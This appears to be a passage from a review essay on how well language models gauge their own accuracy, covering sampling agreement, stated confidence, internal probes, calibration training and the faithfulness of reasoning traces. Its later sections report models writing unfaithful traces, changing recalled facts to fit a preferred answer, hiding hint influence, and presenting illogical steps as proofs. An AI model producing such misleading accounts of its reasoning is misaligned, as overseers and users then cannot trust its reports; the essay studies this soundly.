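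Differences in method may explain why Nakkiran and colleagues found more scattered answers. They tested base models following worked examples, while Althoubi tested post-trained models and used a setting that makes answers less random, which tends to increase agreement.

Agreed answers can become more trustworthy even when agreement becomes a weaker signal of accuracy. In a hypothetical example, a model gets 70 of 100 questions right without reasoning, and its samples agree strongly on 63 of the right answers and 9 of the 30 wrong ones, so 12.5% of its agreed answers are wrong. With reasoning, it gets 90 right, and its samples agree strongly on 81 of those and 5 of the 10 wrong ones. The share of errors with strong agreement rises from 30% to 50%, but the share of agreed answers that are wrong falls to about 6%. Reasoning therefore helps someone who accepts agreed answers, but someone who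 relies on disagreement to catch errors will miss a larger share of them.

Reasoning can also improve calibration when a model starts out overconfident. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models. On GPQA, a test of difficult science questions with four options, step-by-step reasoning lowered GPT-4.1 mini's ECE from 0.30 to 0.22. Average agreement stayed at about 80%, but the accuracy of the most common answer rose from 52% to 58%. This brought accuracy closer to confidence, whereas on GSM8K accuracy had risen past it.

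### When every sample is wrong

Without step-by-step prompting, the full-sized GPT-4.1 was more consistent than the mini version but no more accurate. On GPQA, at least 80% of its repeated answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the agreed answer was wrong in 48% of those. Part of that agreement came from a bias toward certain positions in the list of options, which wouldn't affect questions without listed options. Ding's participants wrote their own prompts and didn't record the exact model versions. A smaller repeat with a fixed prompt and recorded versions again found that the full-sized model was more consistent but equally accurate.

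Stronger models can be just as consistent in their rare mistakes. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) reports that GPT-5 got 75 of 77 questions right on an official law-school admission test. It gave the same answer in all five samples on 75 questions. The few errors by leading models appeared in all five samples, so asking again would not have exposed them. If this was true of both GPT-5's errors, checking for disagreement would have flagged two right answers and missed both errors.

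Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation. Their method is designed to detect confabulations, which they define as wrong answers that change with irrelevant details such as the random choice of tokens. For instance, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets might sometimes name the right form of a protein and sometimes a similar but wrong one. The method doesn't help if the model has learned a false answer and gives it every time, as could easily happen with a planted baking temperature or the name of a former prime minister.

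Repeated sampling is more informative for arbitrary facts the model never learned, because nothing in its weights favours one answer, so its answers tend to vary. It can also reveal that a recalled premise is unreliable. But the samples have to come from separate conversations, so that one answer can't influence the next.

### How far this applies to recalled facts

The evidence that reasoning damages calibration comes mainly from mathematics. Nakkiran and colleagues didn't test written reasoning on TriviaQA or SimpleQA, and Althoubi used only mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Their results don't establish that written reasoning makes a model's confidence in a recalled date less reliable.

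Nakkiran and colleagues' explanation doesn't settle the matter either. A model may be able to predict its answer to a simple factual question before writing anything, so a trace should do little harm. But while writing a trace, the model can also recall facts that change its answer, as Gemini 2.5 Flash did when it listed the kings of Nepal, and it might not be able to predict that change before it starts.

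The most relevant evidence on recall is more encouraging. In *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024), which introduced the SimpleQA benchmark, Wei and colleagues asked several OpenAI models each question 100 times. For every model, more frequent answers were more likely to be right. The best calibrated was o1-preview, an early reasoning model. How often it gave its most common answer roughly matched how often that answer was right. So a model that reasons and has been post-trained can still be well calibrated on obscure facts. The comparison doesn't show that reasoning improved calibration, because the models also differed in other ways.

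*The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) compared models with and without reasoning on questions about images. Reasoning improved the calibration of sampling confidence in all 16 combinations of model and question set. On OK-VQA, a set that requires outside knowledge as well as the picture, a small Gemma 3 model's expected calibration error fell from 0.45 to 0.35, which is still large.

Agreement can also predict accuracy better than chance and still be unreliable. Del and colleagues sampled eight answers per question from three reasoning models and found that agreement had an average AUROC of 0.79 in mathematics but only 0.67 in both law and history. At 0.67, a random wrong answer has higher agreement than a random right one about a third of the time, counting ties as half. The law and history questions were multiple-choice and may require some reasoning, but they are closer than algebra to ordinary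 factual questions.

A direct test would switch reasoning on and off in the same model and compare sampling confidence with accuracy on questions that need only recall. Gekhman and colleagues already have answers suitable for this test from their study of recall.

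## Whether models can say how sure they are

A user can ask a model to state how likely its answer is to be right, as a percentage or in words such as "almost certain". This takes much less computation than asking the same question fifty times, which few people will do. Stated confidence requires no access to the model's internals, and for many commercial models it is the only confidence signal a user can get from a single reply.

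In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether models could judge their own answers. The models judged them poorly at first, but much better once the prompt included up to 20 examples, according to *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025). Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict whether they would answer a question correctly. Current models can state their confidence as a percentage without examples, but it is usually too high.

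### A better estimate inside the model

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, compared the confidence that two reasoning models stated with an estimate read from their internal states. They used a linear probe, a simple formula that turns the thousands of numbers in a model's internal state into one probability. It multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1:

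probe score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of numbers in the internal state, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Xi and colleagues chose the w and b that best predicted which of the model's answers to 10,000 TriviaQA questions were right, and left the model itself unchanged. They took the internal state from the last token before the answer, when the reasoning trace was complete. A formula this simple can't work out the answer to a trivia question, so any sign of correctness it picks up must already be present in the model.

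They then tested the probe on 1,000 questions from each of four sets, with ten traces per question. The table shows the results for Qwen3-14B. Lower calibration error (ECE) is better.

| Questions | Accuracy | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 73% | 0.178 | 0.015 |
| Natural Questions | 44% | 0.436 | 0.078 |
| EntityQuestions | 27% | 0.529 | 0.014 |
| SimpleQA Verified | 7% | 0.661 | 0.075 |

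On SimpleQA Verified, the model was right 7% of the time but probably stated about 70% confidence on average. The probe did far better on all four sets, although it was trained only on TriviaQA. The second model, Ministral-3-8B, showed the same pattern.

The SimpleQA result is less impressive than it looks, because always giving 0% confidence would produce an ECE of 0.066, slightly better than the probe's. The EntityQuestions result is more convincing, because the probe ranked right answers above wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.91, against 0.81 for stated confidence. The comparison also excludes replies without a usable number, which made up 28% of Qwen's replies to Natural Questions.

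The probe mostly detects which questions a model can answer, and is much worse at detecting which of the model's answers to a question is right. When Xi and colleagues compared only answers to the same question, the probe's AUROC fell to 0.65 for Qwen and 0.64 for Ministral. Picking the answer with the highest probe score was about as accurate as picking the most common answer, and far less accurate than picking a correct answer whenever there was one.

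The new results bear on a dispute about hidden knowledge, meaning facts that a model holds internally but doesn't express. By Xi and colleagues' account, Gekhman and colleagues argued in 2025 that models know more than their output shows, while Servedio and colleagues found that a model's internal states are poor at identifying the right response among its own attempts. The new results agree with Servedio and colleagues' finding, but they don't contradict Calderon and colleagues' evidence that models store facts they can't recall, because the probe ranked only answers that the model had produced.

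Xi and colleagues' probe improved both calibration and ranking, but *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) found a persistent trade-off between the two among methods that estimate confidence from a model's internal states or reasoning trace.

### Confidence as a sign of commitment

In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, Kumaran (2026) asked what stated confidence measures if it is a poor guide to accuracy. The experiment had two stages and used eight models, four of which reasoned before answering. In the first stage, a model answered a question and then rated its confidence, with no mention of abstention. In the second, the model saw its own answer and chose either to show it to an imaginary user or to reply "I don't know".

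Stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. Across 46 combinations of model, question set and wording, its AUROC averaged 0.16 higher for the choice than for correctness. The gap was about as large in models that reasoned. When the probability a model assigned to its answer token was used instead of stated confidence, the average gap was close to zero.

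Stated confidence could predict abstention better than correctness even if it were only a rough estimate of correctness. If a model abstains whenever its confidence falls below some threshold, its confidence will predict abstention almost perfectly. To test for this, Kumaran took the four models that answered without reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probability could account for. The remainder still predicted whether they abstained, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than chance. In Gemma 4, a linear probe on the internal state just after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUROC of 0.94, but predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.66.

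Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects a readiness to stand by an answer. There is good evidence that stated confidence and the choice to answer or abstain share a source, but that source could still be a sincere, mistaken belief. A person who firmly believes a false date will also report high confidence and refuse to back down. The choice is also related to the truth, since every model abstained more often when its answer was wrong. Under either reading, a stated confidence of 95% is stronger evidence that the model will stick to its answer than that the answer is right.

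### Whether reasoning improves stated confidence

Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025) make the main case that reasoning helps models express their confidence, in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*. They compared six reasoning models, each with about 32 billion weights, with ordinary assistants from the same families. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six sets and placed its confidence in each answer in one of ten bands. The table shows three of the pairs on two sets that mainly test recall. NonambigQA is a subset of Natural Questions without the ambiguous questions.

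| Ordinary → reasoning model | TriviaQA accuracy | TriviaQA ECE | NonambigQA accuracy | NonambigQA ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill-Qwen | 71.8% → 72.7% | 0.129 → 0.042 | 51.7% → 49.1% | 0.297 → 0.195 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | 81.4% → 82.4% | 0.084 → 0.029 | 64.0% → 57.0% | 0.246 → 0.209 |
| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | 71.5% → 68.7% | 0.130 → 0.104 | 51.1% → 45.2% | 0.302 → 0.288 |

Calibration improved in every case, even where accuracy fell. Overall, the reasoning models did better on every measure of confidence in 33 of 36 comparisons. That count may be unreliable because the paper's tables give identical figures for two of the six models, QwQ and Qwen3 in its reasoning mode, which looks like a copying error. Without those two, the count is 21 of 24.

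To find the cause, Yoon and colleagues also cut traces short at various points and asked for an answer and a confidence rating. The reasoning models' ratings generally improved as the trace went on, while those of ordinary models did not. They then removed detours from R1-Distill-Qwen's traces, such as considering another answer and rejecting it. The model's ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no trace at all. Removing only the part where the model discussed its own confidence made little difference. So the benefit seems to come from considering alternatives, which gives the model a reason to lower its confidence when another answer looks plausible.

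The evidence that reasoning harms calibration is weaker than its headline claims. Hiremath and Hiremath (2026), in *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning*, argue that more reasoning can make a model overconfident. They tested Llama 3.1 8B on 47 trick questions with four levels of reasoning, set by changing the instructions. They tested a larger model, with 70 billion weights, only without reasoning. Only 42% of all replies were usable. They report that the smaller model's expected calibration error rose from 0.044 without reasoning to 0.104 with a little, then fell to 0.015 with the most.

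Those figures can't be right. By the paper's formula, ECE can never be smaller than the difference between average confidence and average accuracy, which the paper reports as 0.49 without reasoning and 0.25 with the most reasoning. That drop contradicts the paper's title. Reasoning roughly halved the overconfidence, because accuracy rose from 46% to 74% while average confidence rose only from about 95% to 98%.

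Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) provide better evidence for the same conclusion in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*. They tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1, o3-mini and a Gemini 2.0 model on five question sets, including SimpleQA. The models often stated more than 85% confidence in wrong answers, and became more confident in them at higher reasoning settings. Part of that rise could occur because extra reasoning corrects the mistakes a model was unsure about, leaving those it was more confident in.

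Lacombe and colleagues asked models to guess how much confidence climate scientists had assigned to statements in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. Longer reasoning made Gemini 2.5 Flash's guesses too high. This doesn't show how well the model judged its own answers, although *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (2026) cites the result as evidence that extended reasoning makes calibration worse. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the scientists' rating 49% of the time without search and 89% with it, probably because a search could find the reports.

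Much of the disagreement arises because the studies made different comparisons. Yoon and colleagues compared models that reason with models that don't, while Mei and colleagues compared smaller and larger amounts of reasoning. Yoon and colleagues also forced models to reason for longer by adding "Wait" to the end of the trace, and found no reliable improvement. Some reasoning therefore seems to make stated confidence more reliable, but extra reasoning adds little or makes it worse. Zhao and colleagues found a similar pattern for accuracy. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

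### Knowledge subjects and reasoning subjects

*Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (Tao, Dong and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to directly comparing confidence in recalled and reasoned claims. The team tested 80 models on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions, and measured confidence in three ways: token probabilities, a number the model stated, and the hedging in the model's wording, which another model scored. The wording measure worked best, and its average AUROC was more than 10% higher in mathematics, physics, biology and health than in law, history, philosophy and psychology. The other two measures showed the same pattern.

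Tao and colleagues also compared Qwen3 models in their ordinary and reasoning modes, and found that reasoning consistently improved the confidence estimates. Post-training improved them too in their study, whereas Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-training often damages sampling confidence. A model can evidently get better at describing its uncertainty while its repeated answers become too uniform.

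Dividing questions by subject only roughly separates recall from reasoning. Biology and health questions depend heavily on recalled facts, and a law question may require several steps of argument. Yoon and colleagues' results allow a partial check because they include plain trivia and separate mathematics from other subjects. The table shows the AUROC of stated confidence. SuperGPQA is a harder multiple-choice set covering graduate-level subjects.

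| Reasoning model | TriviaQA | MMLU-Pro, mathematics | MMLU-Pro, other | SuperGPQA, mathematics | SuperGPQA, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen | 0.78 | 0.84 | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| GLM-Z1 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.63 | 0.57 |
| EXAONE Deep | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Within each multiple-choice set, confidence was more informative in mathematics than in other subjects, as Tao and colleagues would predict. But confidence on plain trivia was nearly as informative as on MMLU-Pro mathematics, and more informative than on SuperGPQA mathematics. It was least informative on specialist questions outside mathematics, many of which require both recall and reasoning. The test formats also differ. Lucky guesses weaken the link between confidence and accuracy in multiple-choice tests, while trivia ranges from widely documented facts to obscure ones, which makes easy and hard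 questions simpler to tell apart. So the evidence doesn't support a general rule that models judge their reasoning better than their recall.

Mei and colleagues describe reasoning models as well calibrated on knowledge retrieval but poorly calibrated on questions that need expertise. They add that high accuracy often hides overconfidence. A model that states 95% confidence in every answer will look well calibrated on easy facts but very poorly calibrated on SimpleQA.

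### Rewarding accurate confidence

The simplest remedy is to correct the stated confidence afterwards. If answers given with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, software can replace every 90 with a 60. Xi and colleagues fitted such a correction to Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, where it cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.178 to 0.013. On the other three datasets, average ECE fell only from 0.542 to 0.274. This kind of correction also can't improve the ranking of answers by confidence, because answers with the same stated confidence receive the same new number.

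Training can change how the model produces the number in the first place. In 2025, Damani and colleagues added a penalty based on the Brier score to the usual reward for right answers. As Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, set it out, the reward is:

reward = z − (c − z)²

Here z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and c is the stated confidence. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right. If it states 100%, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it states 60%, the expected penalty falls to 0.24 and the reward rises to 0.36. In general, the expected reward is highest when the model states its true chance p of being right. That reward is p², which rises with p, so the model still gains by answering correctly. If the reward were only the penalty, a model could score perfectly by always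 giving wrong answers and stating 0%.

*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) used the same reward in a different form on factual questions. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.383 to 0.049, while accuracy rose slightly, from 34.5% to 35.8%.

They also trained a model to write a marker in its trace whenever it was unsure of a fact, early enough for a search to help. A right answer earned 5 points without the marker and 3.5 with it, while a wrong answer earned −2 without the marker and 0 with it, so using the marker scores higher on average when the chance of being right is below 57%. The share of wrong answers that came with a marker rose from 38% to 59%. Accuracy rose from 18% to 29%, but the share of replies that ended with an answer in the required form also rose from 59% to nearly 100%, which may explain much of the gain.

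Wang and colleagues found a weakness in training with the Brier penalty. A reward can reinforce only the confidence levels that a model produces during training, and three models they examined stated confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of replies. When they trained Qwen3-8B with the penalty, its expected calibration error (ECE) fell, but its confidence scores got no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones. Accuracy was 39% lower on a hard mathematics test than on an easier one, but average confidence was only 10% lower.

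To fix this, they first fine-tune the model on examples that cover the whole range of confidence. The target confidence for each reply is the average of the model's success rate on that question and the reply's own score, which is 100% if right and 0% if wrong. If a model solves a problem 30% of the time, its right replies get a target of 65% and its wrong ones 15%, so the average across all replies is still 30%. This improved both calibration and ranking with five training methods, on 16 sets of mathematics and general reasoning questions.

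### Confidence before and after reasoning

In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning, because a model can at first judge only how likely it is to solve the problem, but can later judge a particular answer. If six of eight attempts at a problem succeed, the target for the first number is 75% in all eight attempts. The target for the second is 100% in the six that succeeded and 0% in the two that failed. The model earns separate rewards for a right answer and for the accuracy of each number.

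Training everything at once didn't work because the first confidence number got stuck on a handful of values. For a model with 7 billion weights, the researchers therefore trained that number alone for 400 of the 500 steps. All the training questions were mathematics problems, so tests on trivia show how far the skill transfers from reasoning to recall. The table shows the ECE of the confidence stated after the answer, or of the only confidence the model stated.

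| Training of the 7-billion-weight model | Mathematics | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 0.208 | 0.276 | 0.720 |
| Reward for right answers only | 0.211 | 0.317 | 0.789 |
| Brier penalty added | 0.092 | 0.161 | 0.546 |
| Confidence before and after reasoning | 0.028 | 0.082 | 0.296 |

The Brier row is Finlay and colleagues' own run of Damani and colleagues' method. Stating confidence twice worked best in all three columns and had little effect on accuracy. The mathematics results look somewhat better than they should, because the researchers used the same test problems to choose which version of each model to report. The trivia results don't have this problem, and they show a real but partial transfer. On SimpleQA, the model was right about 5% of the time, so it was still badly overconfident with an ECE of 0.296. A larger model, with 30 billion weights, improved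 its ECE on SimpleQA from 0.887 to 0.399.

Reasoning moved the model's confidence in the right direction, but only slightly. On the question sets outside mathematics, confidence after reasoning was on average 5 points higher than before when the answer was right, and 3.6 points lower when it was wrong. So most of the final confidence was already set before the model began reasoning. That fits Xi and colleagues' finding that the internal signal mainly concerns the question.

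### Teaching a model to state its probe score

Xi and colleagues then trained models to state confidence that matched the probe's score, since users of a commercial chatbot can't run a probe. They sampled 20 traces for each TriviaQA training question, scored each trace with the probe, and replaced the model's stated confidence with that score. In one trace, Qwen3-14B wrongly named York, instead of Glasgow, as the first UK city to be a European City of Culture and stated 85% confidence. The probe's score was 66%, so the researchers changed 85 to 66 in the trace and the final reply but left the wrong answer unchanged. They used a second model to help discard traces whose wording conflicted with the new number, then fine-tuned the base version of Qwen3-14B on 10,000 of the edited traces.

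The resulting model had an ECE of 0.024 on TriviaQA, compared with 0.178 for the original. On the other three sets, average ECE fell from 0.542 to 0.113. Giving every trace for a question the average of that question's probe scores reduced ECE further, to 0.012 on TriviaQA and 0.099 on the other sets. The same fine-tuning without the new numbers left ECE on the other sets at 0.522, so the improvement came from the numbers.

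A more obvious training target is the share of the model's attempts at each question that were correct. Xi and colleagues tried it, and ECE on the other three sets was 0.227, twice as high as with the probe scores. This is surprising, because the share of correct attempts was the better estimate of the model's accuracy on the training questions. Their explanation is that the probe score depends only on information in the model's internal state, so a model can learn to produce it for new questions. The share of correct attempts also depends on differences that aren't reflected in that state, which the model can only memorise. The trained models did match the probe scores more closely, which supports their explanation.

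Nobody has shown that confidence learned this way on trivia carries over to reasoning. On a set of math problems, the original probe still ranked answers better than chance, but its probabilities were no longer accurate. For multiple-choice questions, Xi and colleagues repeated the procedure with new training data, and calibration again improved.

That experiment also found errors the method can't catch. The researchers asked each question with the options in four different orders. When the model chose the same wrong answer every time, the probe still gave that answer an average score of 0.67, and the trained model's stated confidence was also high.

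## Audits of the reasoning itself

A stated confidence of 90% reduces a whole answer to one number. If the model also shows its reasoning, a reader can check each premise and step to see where the answer might fail. How much this helps depends on whether the steps are sound and whether the model used them to reach its answer.

### Reasoning from true and false premises

The philosopher Alvin Goldman argued in *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) that whether people count a belief as justified depends on how reliably the process behind it produces true beliefs. A good look at a mountain goat from 30 yards away usually leads to a true belief about what it is, while guesswork and wishful thinking often lead to false ones.

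Reasoning doesn't quite fit this account, because even flawless logic can lead from false premises to a false conclusion. Goldman therefore required only that reasoning be conditionally reliable, meaning that a large enough share of its conclusions are true when its premises are true.

Goldman treated memory the same way. Someone who learned the wrong year for Lincoln's birth can remember it for decades, just as well as someone who learned the right one, 1809. The same applies to a language model's claims. Recall worked properly in the model that Slocum and colleagues trained to believe that cakes should be baked at 450°F, but the training text was wrong. Recall can be no more accurate than the training text, and reasoning depends on what the model recalls or reads. In Goldman's view, a person knows something only if the whole history of the belief is sound.

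Goldman also held that a belief can stay justified after the person has forgotten the evidence for it. Many claims that a model recalls are similar, since it may have learned a date from an excellent source that it can't name.

Goldman raised, but did not solve, the problem of how broadly to define a process. Only a type of process has a track record, such as being right 80% of the time, and the process behind any single answer belongs to many types. A model's answer about an 1880s court case is an instance of recall, of recall about law, and of recall about obscure Victorian law, and the model's accuracy probably differs for each. If the type is narrow enough to cover only that one answer, its record is either 0% or 100%. A reasonable compromise is to use the narrowest type that has enough test results to give a stable accuracy figure.

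### Long chains and separate routes

Suppose an argument needs five premises, each 95% likely to be true, and their errors are independent. The chance that all five are true is:

0.95⁵ = 0.77

If an argument rests on ten independent premises, each 95% likely to be true, the chance that all ten are true is about 60%. For that chance to reach 95%, each premise would need to be about 99.5% likely. Long arguments built on recalled facts are therefore easy to trust too much, since no single premise looks doubtful.

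The 77% is the chance that the premises are all true, which isn't the same as the chance that the conclusion is true. If s is the chance that every premise is true, r is the conditional reliability of the reasoning, and q is the chance that the conclusion is true even though a premise is false, then:

chance the conclusion is true = s × r + (1 − s) × q

If s is 0.77, r is 0.98 and q is about a half, as it might be for a yes-or-no question, the result is 87%. For a question with hundreds of possible answers, such as a birthday, q is close to zero and the result is about 76%. So a yes-or-no answer can be right fairly often despite shaky reasoning.

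The arithmetic works in the reader's favour when there are several routes to the same conclusion and any of them would do. A model might recall the year of an event, work it out from someone's age at the time, and find it in a document. If each route is right 80% of the time and the errors are independent, at least two of the three will be right:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896

That is about 90%, although an argument that needed all three to be right would succeed only 51% of the time.

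Both calculations assume independent errors, which is rarely exactly true. If all five premises come from one article that has a 95% chance of being entirely right and is otherwise entirely wrong, they are all true 95% of the time, so the 77% is too pessimistic. When separate routes share errors, the calculation is too optimistic. The table shows how often a majority of routes are right when each is 80% reliable. The last column includes a 10% chance that a common cause, such as a widely repeated myth, makes every route wrong.

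| Number of routes | Independent errors | 10% chance of a shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 3 | 90% | 87% |
| 5 | 94% | 89% |
| 9 | 98% | 90% |

If the routes share an error, adding more of them cannot raise the figure above 90%. Repeated answers from one model come from the same weights, so their agreement is weaker evidence than the middle column suggests. A document may not be independent of the model's memory either, because both could contain a mistake from the same web page. Three different chatbots are also not independent sources if their developers trained them on much the same text.

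### False steps and right answers

A reasoning trace that gives Florence Nightingale's death as 3 August 1910, ten days too early, will still lead to the correct conclusion that she died before Mother Teresa was born, so anyone grading only the answer would miss the mistake.

The audit of recalled facts by Gekhman and colleagues suggests that the accuracy of a trace often doesn't match the accuracy of its answer. On SimpleQA Verified, some traces with a false fact still ended in the right answer, and more than half of the traces with only true facts ended in a wrong one. The second result is more worrying for judging an answer by checking the facts that lead up to it. The answer to a question of pure recall depends on the last fact, which the model can get wrong after getting everything else right.

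This also matters for training, because a reward for right answers reinforces everything in a successful trace, including any false steps. Gekhman and colleagues suggest using process rewards, which score the steps themselves, to encourage models to write facts that prove true when checked. They haven't yet trained a model this way.

Bad steps also lead to right answers in mathematics. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reports that some models reached correct answers to hard problems through clearly illogical reasoning and presented the results as if they had proved them. The researchers counted a case only if the model didn't acknowledge the illogical step in its trace and called it illogical when asked about it in a separate run. In these cases, then, the models could identify the flaw but didn't correct it in their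 own solutions.

Zhang, Press and colleagues found something similar with facts in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (2023). They asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 questions such as whether a large number is prime. The models tended to answer yes or no straight away and then support a wrong answer with a false claim, such as an incorrect factorisation. When the researchers presented the false claim separately, the models could often tell that it was wrong. The problem arose partly because the models committed to an answer before doing any work. Current reasoning models work before answering, which should help, but they can also commit to an answer early in a trace. Slocum and colleagues found that a model rarely changed a position once it had taken one.

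Models sometimes correct themselves, particularly when they can run a test. Maier (2026), in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*, describes an experiment in which 35 laboratories ran 936 AI agents (models that carry out long tasks with tools) for twelve weeks. The agents wrote 936 studies, reviewed one another's work, and recorded which output file each of 1.92 million published figures came from. Most of the studies trained or examined small language models, so other agents could check a result by running the code. Before publishing their studies, 20 of the 62 agents in the first laboratory openly corrected something they had claimed. They made 32 corrections in total, many within hours of announcing a result.

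That is a good sign, but the count isn't a success rate, because it leaves out errors that an agent never noticed, and an agent that made no corrections may have had none to make. The count also comes from a setting where a program's output could show that the agent was wrong, whereas a model trying to recall a date it partly remembers can check it only against what is stored in its own weights.

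### Whether a trace shows what produced the answer

Researchers call a reasoning trace faithful if it matches the process that produced the answer. An unfaithful trace can still contain a sound argument, but its premises may not have influenced the answer, so a reader can't use them to work out how the model might have gone wrong.

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) describes an early test that cuts off a model's reasoning after each sentence and asks for an answer. If the answer stops changing halfway through, the model had probably settled on it by then and wrote the rest afterwards, which is known as post-hoc reasoning. Post-hoc reasoning isn't always unfaithful, because a model might settle on an answer quickly and then accurately set out its reasons.

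Settled answers and unfaithful traces may occur on different questions. According to *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), when models already leaned strongly towards an answer, they mostly gave it with or without a trace. Unfaithful traces were more common when models leaned only weakly. If that holds generally, a model's stated reasons are least dependable on the questions where a reader would most like to see its real ones.

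Another approach is to give the model a reason to choose an answer and check whether its reasoning trace mentions that reason. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues added hints about the answer to questions and looked for cases where a hint changed the model's answer but didn't appear in the trace. Tests of this kind have repeatedly found such omissions. These tests are convincing because the researchers know what changed the answer, but most users don't put misleading hints in their questions.

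Arcuschin and colleagues therefore looked for unfaithful traces on ordinary questions. They wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that compare two things in opposite orders, such as "Did film A come out later than film B?" and "Did film B come out later than film A?" The correct answer to one question in each pair is Yes and to the other No. Fifteen assistants and one base model answered each question ten times, reasoning step by step each time.

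In one pair of questions, the researchers asked Gemini 2.5 Flash whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. The model reasoned that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered No. The researchers also asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, to which the same reasoning would have given Yes. Instead, the model reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and again answered No. In 200 attempts at each question, it answered No 99% of the time to the first and 63% to the second.

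Random mistakes could also produce contradictions, so the researchers flagged a pair only if the model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points and its mistakes matched a general bias towards Yes or towards No on questions of that type. The table shows the share of pairs they flagged for some of the models.

| Model | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 13.49% |
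| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without extended reasoning | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with up to 1,024 tokens of reasoning | 0.04% |

Models trained to reason did much better. The lowest figure represents only two pairs. It rose slightly when the researchers let Claude reason for up to 64,000 tokens, because the model then invented reasons to answer some questions it had previously declined. Zhao and colleagues saw the same thing with factual questions as reasoning got longer.

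The test catches only one pattern, a systematic lean towards Yes or No, and a model could pass it while producing traces that are unfaithful in other ways. These percentages therefore don't measure how often a trace is unfaithful. The flagged pairs are also somewhat uncertain. When the researchers took far more samples from the eight models with the lowest rates, an average of 76% of the flagged pairs still met the criteria.

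The most important finding for factual claims is that the models often arrived at the contradictions by changing the facts. A model would give a film one release date in the first question and a different date in the second, so that it could give the same answer to both. Each trace looked reasonable on its own and its logic could be valid, so checking the logic alone would not always reveal the problem.

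Arcuschin and colleagues think that the model leans towards an answer and then produces facts to fit it. In support, they report that a model's internal state partly revealed the lean before the reasoning began. They also acknowledge that a change in wording may instead lead the model to recall different facts, and that it then bases its answer on those facts. This is quite plausible, because wording strongly affected recall in experiments by Jang and colleagues. Under either explanation, the dates in a trace depend partly on how the user put the question, which the user can easily check by asking it the other way round.

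All these models are now old, and the later research is still incomplete. *Lie to Me* (2026) extends the tests to open models with 7 billion to 685 billion weights, because earlier studies had mostly tested commercial models or DeepSeek's. It cites evidence that unfaithful traces tend to be longer, but Arcuschin and colleagues found almost no link between length and contradiction, so length is probably not a reliable warning sign. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) compares the trace with the final answer, since a model may mention an influence in one and omit it from the other. Users of services that hide the trace see only the answer and perhaps a summary, so they may miss influences that the model mentions only in the trace.

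### Proofs that a computer can check

In mathematics, a proof can be checked without trusting the model or its trace. A proof assistant such as Lean is a program that checks whether each step of a proof written in a formal language follows by fixed rules from the axioms, the definitions or earlier steps. If a model invents a theorem or skips a difficult case, the check fails.

If a model gets 99.9% of steps right and its errors are independent, a 10,000-step proof it writes will be free of mistakes about once in 22,000 attempts. A reader who can't check such a proof should dismiss it. But a proof checker identifies the steps that fail, so the model can repair them and try again, and once the proof passes, the model's error rate no longer matters.

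OpenAI released a proof of this sort on 26 October 2026, showing that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the particles that carry the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* (Linford, 2026) reported in November that physicists appointed by OpenAI had affirmed the Lean version, while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased. Other experts would have had little basis for judging an ordinary proof until they could read it.

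A proof checker doesn't verify that the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but accidentally defines a prime as any number that isn't divisible by 2. The proof is then trivial, because every even number is 1 plus an odd number. Lean would accept the proof because it follows from the definitions, but it wouldn't prove anything about real primes.

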